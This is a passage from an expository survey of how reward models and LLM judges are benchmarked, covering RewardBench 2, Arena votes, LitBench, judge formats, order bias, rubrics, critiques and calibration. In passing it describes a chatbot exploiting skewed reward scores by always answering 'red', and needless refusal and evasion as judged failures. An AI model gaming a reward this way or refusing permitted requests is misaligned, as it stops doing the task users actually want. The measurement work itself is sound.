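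| Safety | 450 | Declines a request that it should not fulfil | GPT-4o applied written rubrics, and people checked every item |
| Focus | 495 | Addresses the question | Models answered slightly altered prompts to produce the wrong answers, and people checked the method but not every item |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers | The researchers wrote the items with help from AI and checked them by hand |

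Many of the labels don't come from people, even though the prompts may. In Factuality, GPT-4o first sorted answers into accurate and inaccurate. Some answers contained natural mistakes, and others came from models told to add subtle errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four answers, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which it disagreed with GPT-4o. A wrong label could remain if both models missed the same false claim.

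Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the labels that passed this check, but it scored only 73.3% on Factuality when the team later tested it as a judge. One likely reason is the question format. The team asked each judge both to choose among four answers and to rate each answer from 1 to 10, then reported whichever method worked better. Judges that rated answers often gave several the same number, which earned only part of a point.

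If one answer to an instruction-following item obeys the rule and another is better written, it isn't obvious which should win. Malik and colleagues therefore took all four answers to a prompt from the same model, to keep their general quality similar. They also dropped rules that ruined the writing, such as requiring each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet.

The wrong answers in Focus are fluent but don't answer the question asked. For example, one prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the wrong answers instead discuss the bombings' effects on international relations, the environment and American public opinion.

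The safety domain can reveal evaluators that are too permissive, but not ones that are too cautious. In every item, one answer declines and three comply, so an evaluator that always favored refusals would score very well.

The prompts in Ties have several right answers, like the earlier request for a color of the rainbow. Suppose a reward model gives red 3.0, green 2.8 and blue 2.6, while the wrong answers brown and pink get 1.5 and 1.2. It passes the first check because every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. The second check requires the gap between the lowest right answer and the highest wrong one to be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest right answers. Here those gaps are 1.1 and 0.4 points, so the model passes again. If it gave red 4.5, the right answers would differ by up to 1.9 points and it would fail. A chatbot trained with such scores would gain more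 by switching from blue to red than by switching from brown to blue, and could end up answering "red" every time. The domain's score is a weighted combination of both checks.

Malik and colleagues deliberately left subjective cases out of RewardBench 2. They argue that benchmarks based on people's preferences make those preferences training targets, although other people might not share them. In the Safety domain, they also removed subjective matters and underspecified requests, because developers still debate how a chatbot should handle them. These exclusions make the labels easier to defend, but RewardBench 2 has no domain for length, format or taste, which caused many of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. A high score is therefore no evidence that an evaluator handles these as people would like.

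### Scores on RewardBench 2

The results vary much more between domains than the averages suggest. These are five of the leading evaluators in the published table, with scores in percent:

| Evaluator | Average | Factuality | Instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
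| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B (judge) | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 76.7 | 78.5 | 37.2 | 70.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

The specialized reward models score near the maximum on Safety and Focus but do poorly on precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, is far ahead in math but behind in Focus. According to the paper's introduction, leading models score below 40% on instructions and below 70% on math, but the best entries in the table exceed both figures. Small differences in instruction scores mean little because the category has only 160 prompts, which gives a score near 50% a margin of error of about eight points.

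These evaluators date from 2025, and newer ones probably score higher. A June 2026 copy of Wizwand lists a top score of 92.1% on RewardBench 2 but doesn't name the model. It also lists 57.5% as the best result on precise instructions, which is below the 66.3% in the table. Its records are therefore incomplete, and the 92.1% is weak evidence.

### Votes on coding, math and everyday questions

For a more recent comparison with human votes, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, tested two reward models on pairs from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. The company behind the site built one of them and trained it on more than five million human preference pairs. The other, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, is public. The test covered only pairs with a clear winner:

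| Domain | Pairs | Arena's reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Math | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday questions | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Both models did best in math, perhaps because voters who can check a result usually prefer the correct one. The pattern is weaker in PPE, where GPT-4o matched 72.6% of votes on math prompts and 67.7% on coding prompts. For Arena's model, the scores in the other three domains are too close, and the samples too small, to rank those domains.

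The public model averages 78.4% on RewardBench 2, but its coding result is barely distinguishable from guessing. RewardBench 2 doesn't cover coding, so a developer looking only at the average would have no warning of this weakness. Arena's model is about four times as large and was trained on votes like those in the test, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these two advantages.

### Creative writing

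*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) covers story writing. Because stories have no correct answer, it uses votes from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, where members write stories for a shared prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. The test set has 2,480 pairs of stories written by people, and the story with more upvotes in each pair counts as the better one.

Upvotes depend on more than quality, so the team filtered the pairs. Each story needed at least ten upvotes, and the totals within a pair had to differ by at least 25%. The winner also had to be the later post, since an older story has had more time to collect votes. Longer stories still won 65% of the time, so the team removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

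The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the upvotes on 73% of pairs, while small open models agreed on only 56% to 60%. Reward models that the team trained on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum reached 78%, though they were far smaller than the leading judges.

These labels reflect the taste of one forum, but some evidence suggests that they also reflect features of the writing itself. A simple model that used features such as introspection, emotional resonance and shifts in tone predicted 61.2% of the winners. When Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs, they found that winning stories often had a twist or a surprising joke, and that grammatical errors rarely explained a loss.

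The trained models did much worse on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the team's best reward model scored them. When 46 crowd workers compared the highest- and lowest-scoring stories for each prompt, they chose the highest-scoring one only 56.4% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with 78%, because an upvote total combines many readers' opinions, while each crowd worker gave only their own. But the best and worst of 64 stories should be fairly easy to tell apart, so the reward model probably learned a good deal that applies only to Reddit or only to human-written stories.

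### Images, sound, agents and longer conversations

*Omni-Reward* (2025) tests reward models on more than text. Its nine tasks include answering questions about images, video and audio, and producing images, video, audio and 3D objects. An evaluator that does well on text can do poorly on other kinds of content. In comparisons without ties, Phi-4-Multimodal-Instruct matched the preference label on 81% of text pairs but only 39% of 3D-object pairs, worse than guessing. The paper's own reward model scored 86% on text and 78% on 3D objects, but 66% on both audio generation and image editing.

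Agents are also difficult to evaluate because the evaluator has to judge a whole sequence of actions. AgentRewardBench (2025) compares judges with human annotations of agents that use websites, and *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) does the same for agents that operate phones. In the phone study, annotators watched a recording of each run and reviewed screenshots from before and after each action. They noted whether the task was possible, whether the agent completed it, and whether it took an efficient route, repeated itself or caused side effects. A single label for success would miss side effects, such as an agent changing an unrelated setting while booking the right flight.

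*RankJudge* (2026) tests judges on longer conversations, using artificial dialogues about machine learning research, biomedicine and company finances. Judges have to recognize failures such as evasion, needless refusal or not asking for clarification. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first of 21 judges. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked lower than its general ability would suggest, so a model that writes good answers isn't necessarily a good judge of them. Weak judges labeled far too many failures as evasion.

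### What an average hides

A developer who chooses an evaluator by its average score can pick the wrong one for a particular job. In PPE's correctness part, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 68% and the much smaller reward model Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B averaged 64%. Claude led by 86% to 68% in math, but on coding problems it scored 54%, close to guessing, while the smaller model scored 74%.

An average also depends on how much weight each domain gets. RewardBench 2 weights its six domains equally, so each of the 102 prompts in Ties counts almost five times as much as each of the 495 in Focus. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores higher than QRM-Gemma-2-27B under this weighting, 79.5% to 76.7%, but QRM-Gemma would lead 83.0% to 80.4% if every prompt counted equally. Equal domain weights keep the large domains from dominating the average, but they don't correspond to what people ask chatbots or to any particular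 developer's needs.

Averages over several benchmarks have the same problem on a larger scale. *EnGRICH* (2026) reports an unweighted mean of seven benchmarks, including LitBench and a set of 1,959 writing comparisons from LM Arena. The benchmarks differ in size, difficulty and what their labels mean, so a one-point gain in the mean could come from better performance on math or from closer agreement with Reddit users' preferences in fiction.

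An average score can't make up for domains that a benchmark leaves out. RewardBench 2 has no separate domain for coding, creative writing or multi-turn conversations. PPE has human votes on coding and math, but no category for medical questions, personal advice or emotional support. Human votes on refusals are especially scarce. PPE's filter removed many of the prompts that might have led to refusals, RMB's labels for harmful requests come from GPT-4, and RewardBench 2 relies on rubrics and its researchers' judgment. These benchmarks therefore provide little data for testing whether an evaluator agrees with the public about when a chatbot should refuse.

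## Should evaluators be tested on pairs, scores or written critiques?

Most of these benchmarks have an evaluator choose between answers. People and AI judges can also score an answer, rate it on several criteria, work through a checklist or write a critique. The format matters because the same judge can agree with people in one format and disagree with them in another.

### One request in six formats

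Suppose a user wants a note of at most 40 words asking a neighbor, Rosa, to water the plants from 3 to 10 May. Note A is cheerful and promises Rosa a present, but gives only the first date. Note B is plain and gives both dates.

| Format | What the rater does | What the evaluator produces | How researchers compare them | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Picks A or B | A verdict, or a score for each | Share of matching choices | A tiny difference counts as much as a large one |
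| Choice among several | Picks the best of, say, four | A verdict, or four scores | Share of matching choices | The other answers can affect the choice |
| Absolute score | Rates each note from 1 to 5 | A score for each | Correlation, or average gap | Unequal answers get the same score |
| Separate criteria | Rates completeness, warmth and so on | A score for each criterion | One criterion at a time | A general impression colors every rating |
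| Checklist or rubric | Writes the requirements or ticks them off | A tick for each requirement, often with weights | By item or by total | Anything missing from the list doesn't count |
| Written critique | Explains what is good or bad | A text | By verdict, by reasons, or by the revision it leads to | Two good critiques can make different points |

Ten raters compare the notes, and nine choose B because Rosa needs to know when she can stop. When the same raters score each note separately, all ten give both a 4. The two results are consistent, since a rater may think A deserves 3.7 and B 4.2 and round both to 4. An evaluator that gives each note a 4 would match the human scores perfectly, but its scores wouldn't show that nine of the ten raters prefer B.

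Scoring each criterion separately can show differences that an average hides. If note A gets 3 for completeness and 5 for warmth, and note B gets 5 for completeness and 3 for warmth, both average 4. An evaluator that swapped the two notes' ratings would get both averages right but every individual rating wrong.

A checklist might give three points for stating both dates, two for asking Rosa to water the plants, and one each for a friendly tone and for staying within 40 words. Note B gets all seven points and note A gets four. If the checklist left out the dates, the notes would tie at four. A critique could point out that note A doesn't give the user's return date, which also tells the user how to fix it.

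The test could also include note C, which gives the wrong month, and note D, which is 90 words long. If an evaluator picks B over each of the other three notes 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it picks B from all four about 73% of the time ($0.9^3$). A reward model's errors usually aren't independent, because all three comparisons use B's score and one mistake in it can lose them all. If the four scores had normally distributed errors of equal size, the figure would be about 78%. Either way, the evaluator scores lower with four notes than with two, although its ability hasn't changed.

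Extra answers can also change how a judge ranks the original two. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3 judges each rank three answers, then replaced one answer. The larger judge reversed the order of the other two in 7.1% of cases, and the smaller judge did so in 10.5%. When the replaced answer came first in the list, the rates rose to 13.5% and 17.0%.

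### Pairs or scores?

Tripathi and colleagues also compared pairs with scores directly, using four open models as judges. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared pairs, and in 9% when they scored each answer from 1 to 7.

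In a second test, both answers obeyed formatting rules that a program could check, and the instructions told the judges to consider only those rules. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When they compared the same answers directly, they called a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties. Picking a winner was clearly a mistake in this test. The switches on MT-Bench are harder to interpret, because people like assertive answers too, and the experiment didn't measure whether people would also have switched.

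*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found that GPT-5 agreed with a reference more often when it compared two answers directly than when it scored them. The reference was a quality score supplied with the dataset, which is weaker evidence of what people prefer than a direct vote. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers both ways. It could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 59.8% of the pairs tied, compared with 3.9% in direct comparison. With a tie counted as half a correct choice, GPT-5 agreed with the reference 60.5% of the time when scoring and 80.6% when comparing directly. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5's scores tied but the reference had a winner, and direct comparison picked that winner 78.5% of the time.

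The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Tripathi and colleagues often used answers of equal quality, so a tie was correct, but the reference had a winner in most of Landesberg's pairs, so a judge that called a tie had missed a difference. Judges tend to overlook real differences when they score answers and to act on differences that don't matter when they compare them.

In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini were both worse at choosing among four answers when they compared every possible pair than when they used scores. A developer who plans to have a judge choose among four answers should therefore test it on that task.

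Correlation can also make scores look more useful than they are. Across 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts get better answers than others, and a judge that detects this can have a fairly high correlation even if it isn't very good at choosing between two answers to the same prompt.

A judge's scores can conflict with its own choice between two answers. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) checked about 10,800 pairs and found conflicts on 28% of them for GPT-4o and 23% for Llama-3.1-70B. It counted a pair as a conflict if the judge gave both answers the same score but then picked a winner.

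Rounding causes some of these conflicts. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. Suppose a judge gives note A a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3, and note B a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5. It will usually write 4 for both, but the averages are 3.6 and 4.4. Using such averages on a 100-point scale reduced GPT-4o's conflicts from 28.0% to 22.6%, so rounding caused only a small share of them. A judge can also be shown both answers and asked to rate each from 1 to 9, as in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025). This keeps the comparison and records the size of the difference.

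A finer scale doesn't necessarily bring a judge's scores closer to people's. For *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six LLM judges score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Everyone could use fractions, so only the range changed. The students' average scores were closest to the judges' on the 0–5 scale and furthest on the 0–10 scale. The best scale varied between the six source benchmarks, but those differences are uncertain because each benchmark supplied only 25 items.

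Scores can also change when the prompt stays the same. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that judges often gave the same text different scores on repeated runs, and that in the worst cases the ratings were almost arbitrary. A benchmark that runs each judge only once can't separate this noise from disagreement with people.

### Answer order and ties

A judge that compares two answers should reach the same verdict whichever answer comes first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a test of this on 1,120 pairs. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite was inconsistent in 25% of cases, Qwen3-4B in 44% and Llama3-8B in 76%.

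Stronger judges are often less affected by answer order, but not always. *Reliability without Validity* measures how far one position's share of wins is from 50% when every pair is shown in both orders. On MT-Bench, the gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Flash and Qwen almost always gave the same verdict when they saw the same prompt again, so repeated runs would not have revealed the bias. This measure can also miss inconsistency. If a judge changed its verdict on 40% of pairs when the order was swapped, but favored the first position in half of those pairs and the second in the other half, the gap would be zero.

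A judge's bias toward the first or second answer can vary between tasks. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 329 comparisons of summaries in which GPT-4o-mini's verdict depended on the order, and the model favored the second summary in 83% of them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. The second sample is small, but the difference suggests that a correction developed for one task may not work on others.

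Researchers who show a judge each pair of answers in both orders usually record a tie if the verdicts differ. This removes the advantage of position but mixes inconsistent verdicts with genuine ties. It also produces contradictions, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. In *TrustJudge*, GPT-4o's verdicts contained at least one contradiction in 24.3% of groups of five answers. Adding up the judge's probabilities from both orders instead reduced this to 6.0% and raised exact agreement with human-checked labels from 78.7% to 81.5%.

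Not all of these combinations are mistakes. If the first of three notes to Rosa is very slightly better than the second, and the second very slightly better than the third, an evaluator might notice only the difference between the first and the third. A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is much harder to defend.

Researchers also have to decide how to handle pairs that people rate as ties. *Reliability without Validity* follows the common practice of leaving them out when it calculates raw agreement on MT-Bench, so a judge gets no credit for recognizing that two answers are equally good. The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 tests a similar ability, but only for correct answers.

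### What one overall score leaves out

An overall score combines many judgments, and people may give some of them little weight. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate 900 texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Another group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and needless refusal. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

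Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request had much less effect, although they can do more damage. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but they were too rare for the study to show whether people cared about them.

Asking raters about each criterion separately helps only if they can judge each one independently. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a text that a model had written for a different prompt. The mismatch made the text irrelevant but no less true, yet raters also marked it as less factual. Crowdworkers also missed more factual errors in assertive texts than in cautious ones, according to the researchers' own check of a sample. The texts came from 2023 models, but raters would probably have the same difficulties with texts from other models.

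An ordinary reward model gives only one number, so researchers can't see how it scores an answer on each criterion. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) address this with a benchmark called MRMBench. Just before its scoring layer, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers. The team leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a small classifier to predict a label, such as "harmful" or "harmless", from that list. If the classifier does well on new answers, the list must contain information about harm.

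MRMBench repeats this for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with labels from two existing datasets. The easy version has two labels per criterion and the hard version has three. No reward model ranked first on every criterion. In the easy version, RM-Gemma-2B tied for the highest correctness score in the main results (74.5%) but scored only 54.5% on harmlessness. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B led on harmlessness with 90.9%. In the hard version, it scored 87.3% on harmlessness and 51.5% on correctness.

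Some of the scores are less impressive than they look. Five of the eleven reward models in the main results got exactly 90.9% for complexity in the easy version. This suggests that about 91% of the test answers had the same label and that the classifiers predicted it every time. More basically, the test shows what information a reward model contains, but not how the model uses it. A model could represent verbosity perfectly and still reward, penalize or ignore it.

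Huo and colleagues also trained chatbots with ten reward models. On every criterion, the reward models' MRMBench scores correlated above 0.8 with the chatbots' win rates. But the ten reward models came from two base models and otherwise differed only in the amount of preference data used to train them, so the correlation may be weaker among more varied reward models.

A general judge may not be the best tool for a single narrow criterion. Gehrmann tested whether judges could tell if a summary was supported by its source article, using 7,793 summaries that people had rated. The best judge reached a correlation of 0.50 with the human ratings, while an older metric trained on such ratings reached 0.59. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 89% of the summaries, compared with 73% agreement among human raters. The two models probably relied on similar cues, so their agreement is poor evidence that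 either was right.

### Checklists and rubrics

A rubric replaces one vague question with several that are easier to check, but somebody has to choose the questions. Experts can write them, as physicians did for the medical benchmark HealthBench, or a model can generate them for each prompt.

*Rubricon* (2026) presents a method for generating rubrics and tests those rubrics in two ways. The first test scores the same answers with a generated rubric and an expert's rubric, then checks whether the two rank the answers similarly. The second checks whether people preferred the answer with the higher rubric score. A generated rubric could pass the first test and fail the second if both it and the expert's rubric left out something people care about.

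*Rubricon*'s second test used *RubricBench* (2026), a set of 1,147 preference pairs with rubrics written by people. *RubricBench* reports a 27% gap in accuracy between evaluation with human-written rubrics and with model-written ones. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in choosing the criteria rather than applying them.

Rubrics don't get rid of order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shows that a judge's scores can depend on the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores and on the order of the criteria. Developers can reduce this bias by averaging over several orders, but each additional order requires another run of the judge.

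### How to score a critique

The simplest way to score a critique is to check its verdict. CriticBench, an older benchmark, has a model critique a solution to a problem and say whether the solution is correct, then counts the critique as good if that verdict is right. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, had people read a sample of these critiques. In 26% of the sample, or about a third of the critiques with right verdicts, the verdict was right but the critique was poor. Another 15% of the sample were good critiques with the wrong verdict.

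*RealCritic* instead tests whether a critique leads to a better answer. A model reads a solution, criticizes it and writes a corrected version, and the benchmark counts how many corrected versions are right. It has 2,093 solutions to math, science and general reasoning problems. About half were already right, so a model that changed nothing would score about 50%. GPT-4o scored 55.1%, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 65.6%. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o scored only 30.5%, because it spoiled right solutions more often than it fixed wrong ones.

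These models are old, but the method is still useful because it measures whether a critique leads to a better solution, which is often the purpose of a critique. Its main weakness is that a model can ignore the original solution and solve the problem from scratch. Tang and colleagues adjusted the prompt and added a check to discourage this, but a strong problem solver still has an advantage over a strong critic. The method is also much harder to apply to Rosa's note, because no answer key can show that a revision is better.

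Researchers can test written critiques by comparing a judge's reasons with those that people gave. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate reasons, and the team kept items with three to seven of them. A judge then listed its own reasons, and another model matched them with the human ones, using each at most once. A judge that finds three of four human reasons scores 75% on that item.

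One prompt asked for short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human expert preferred the second answer, partly because the first left out the game's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose the second answer. o3's reasons matched three of the expert's four, while o3-mini praised the emoji and clear labels and matched none. The best of the 19 models in the study recovered only about 40% of the human reasons.

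That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of one person's reasons another person would also give. The limit on the number of reasons also caps the score, since a judge allowed only five reasons can match at most 71% of the reasons of a person who gave seven. The ranking of the models is more trustworthy because it was similar on a separate set of creative writing with different annotators.

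### Should a right verdict with a wrong reason count?

A judge choosing between two answers can often be right by luck. Suppose it can tell which answer is better on 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. If it had to pick the best of four answers, and could still tell which was best 60% of the time, it would be right 70% of the time, and only a seventh of its correct verdicts would be lucky guesses.

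AI judges often give poor reasons for correct verdicts. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found flawed critiques behind 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Such mismatches were rare in math, where a wrong method seldom leads to the right number. The researchers called a critique flawed if its main points differed too much from a person's, so some may have made valid points the person left out.

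Whether a correct verdict with a bad reason should count depends on how developers will use the judge. In best-of-N selection, the user never sees the critique, so a correct verdict is useful whatever the reason. If the critique guides a revision, "B is better because it's shorter" doesn't tell the reviser that note A needs a date. The reason can also matter for later verdicts. A judge that prefers shorter notes will choose correctly here but fail when the shorter note is the one without the date. But the written reason may not be what produced the verdict, so a bad critique suggests but doesn't prove that the judge will fail on other pairs.

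A benchmark can report both the share of verdicts that are right and the share that are right and come with a sound reason. There is some evidence that the second figure is worth improving even for developers who only need verdicts. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues trained one judge on verdicts alone and another with a reward that required both a right verdict and reasons similar to the ones people gave. The second judge scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, about 3 and 7 points higher than the first.

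## What does it mean for an evaluator to be calibrated?

A verdict doesn't show how many people would agree with it. An evaluator that picks note B for Rosa might be predicting that nearly everyone prefers it or that a bare majority does. To test that prediction, researchers need a probability. A reward model supplies one through the Bradley-Terry formula. With a judge, developers can ask it to state a probability, read the probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B" as its next word, or run it many times and count the verdicts. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares all three methods.

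Let $p$ be the probability an evaluator gives that a person will prefer answer A. The evaluator is calibrated if, for every value $c$,

$$P(\text{a rater prefers A} \mid p = c) = c.$$

In words, raters should choose A in 70% of the pairs for which the evaluator gives A 70%.

*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) separates two meanings that an evaluator's probability can have. On the triangle question from RewardBench 2, a probability of 70% can only mean how likely the evaluator is to be right. On the goldfish poems, it should estimate the share of readers who prefer a given poem. The two meanings are easy to confuse at 50%, which may mean that readers are evenly split or that the evaluator can't predict which poem they prefer.

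### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Evaluators rarely give exactly the same probability to many pairs, so researchers sort the pairs into groups of similar confidence. Suppose group $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $N$ pairs. Let $\bar p_m$ be the evaluator's average confidence in the answers it picked, and $f_m$ the fraction of those picks that match the label. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two:

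$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert f_m - \bar p_m \rvert.$$

The Brier score doesn't need groups. For each pair, let $p_i$ be the confidence in the picked answer, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the rater also chose it and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both. Here is an invented evaluator on 100 pairs, each with one rater's vote:

| Stated confidence | Pairs | Rater agreed | Observed frequency | Gap | Brier score |
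|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 20 | 15 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| All | 100 | 65 | 65% | 0.09 (ECE) | 0.23 |

The ECE is $0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.09$. The evaluator is overconfident in every group, especially the one where its confidence is highest. In the top row, each of the 22 agreements has a squared error of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and each of the 18 disagreements has a squared error of $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so the Brier score, which is their average, is 0.25.

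Grouping makes ECE easy to read but can hide errors. Suppose an evaluator is 82% confident on half the pairs in a group, and raters agree with it on 92% of them. It is 88% confident on the other half, and raters agree with it on 78%. Average confidence and the frequency of agreement are both 85%, so the gap is zero even though every probability is ten points off. Small groups can inflate ECE. If an evaluator is perfectly calibrated at 90%, chance alone will typically move the frequency of agreement in a group of 20 pairs by about five points, and ECE counts that as error.

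For this reason, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a study of panels of AI judges, relies mainly on the Brier score and on log loss, the loss developers use to train reward models. It describes both as direct measures of calibration, which is a slight overstatement because both also depend on how well the evaluator tells easy pairs from close ones.

### The floor under the Brier score

Suppose a share $q$ of people prefer answer A, and researchers draw one rater at random. With probability $q$ the rater picks A and the evaluator's Brier score on the pair is $(1-p)^2$. Otherwise it is $p^2$. The expected score is therefore

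$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ is the squared error in the evaluator's estimate of the preference share. The term $q(1-q)$ comes from disagreement among raters, so the evaluator can't reduce it. If 70% of people prefer A, an evaluator that predicts 70% has an expected score of 0.21, the lowest possible. Predicting either 50% or 90% raises the expected score to 0.25, and predicting 100% raises it to 0.30.

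When the label is a single rater's vote, the lowest expected Brier score on a pair is $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability that a rater prefers the first response. This floor is 0.25 for an evenly split pair and zero for a unanimous one, so Brier scores from different datasets aren't comparable. A score of 0.22 would be excellent if nearly every pair splits 70 to 30, where the floor is 0.21, but poor if nearly every pair splits 90 to 10, where the floor is 0.09. Using the average vote of $n$ raters as the label lowers the floor to $q(1-q)/n$.

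A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true probability gives the best expected score. Glenn Brier pointed out that forecasters couldn't game his rule, according to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021). Using the absolute difference between $p$ and the vote instead of its square would reward exaggeration, because an evaluator facing a 70 to 30 split would expect to lose 0.42 by giving 70% and only 0.30 by giving 100%.

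Log loss is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Training a reward model with log loss on individual votes therefore pushes its probabilities toward the preference shares, while training on majority labels pushes them toward 0% or 100%.

### Why a perfect model can look miscalibrated

Researchers often test calibration against the majority label, either because it is all they have or out of habit. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that this gives the wrong model the better score.

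Imagine a benchmark on which every pair splits 70 to 30. One evaluator knows this and gives the more popular answer 70% every time. Another always gives it 100%. Both always pick the majority's answer, so against majority labels both are right every time:

| Confidence in the popular answer | ECE, majority labels | ECE, individual votes | Brier, majority labels | Brier, individual votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
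| 70% (the true share) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

Majority labels record a 70 to 30 split as if it were unanimous. An evaluator that correctly predicts that 70% of people prefer a response therefore appears badly underconfident, while one that predicts everyone prefers it appears perfectly calibrated. Changing the formula to the Brier score doesn't help, because it also favors the second evaluator.

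Baan and colleagues demonstrated this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged, for each pair of sentences, whether the first makes the second definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The raters split 35, 34 and 31 on whether a woman who "crafts a design on a loom" is sewing. The researchers built a perfect model by copying the vote shares and compared it with RoBERTa, an ordinary text classifier. They also tested RoBERTa after temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme.

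| Model | Agreement with majority | ECE, majority labels | Average distance from the vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |
| RoBERTa | 74% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa, temperature-scaled | 74% | 0.03 | 0.22 |

The perfect model has the worst ECE of the three. Its score of 0.25 is the average share of people who disagreed with the majority. Temperature scaling removed most of RoBERTa's ECE but brought its probabilities only slightly closer to people's votes. RoBERTa's scaled ECE of 0.03 is also a best case, because the researchers deliberately chose the temperature using the test data.

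ChaosNLI is an extreme case because it was built from sentences that had already divided an earlier panel of five. But preference data can be just as divided. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with ties left out, an average of only 63% of MultiPref's raters chose the more popular answer. An evaluator that copied those vote shares exactly would have an ECE of about 0.37 against majority labels.

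Testing against individual votes avoids the paradox because a randomly drawn vote goes to A with probability $q$. If an evaluator gives A a 70% chance in each of a thousand pairs, and the true shares average 70%, then about 700 of a thousand random votes, one per pair, will go to A. One vote per pair is enough if there are many pairs, so researchers could test calibration on the human votes in PPE, where only one person judged each pair.

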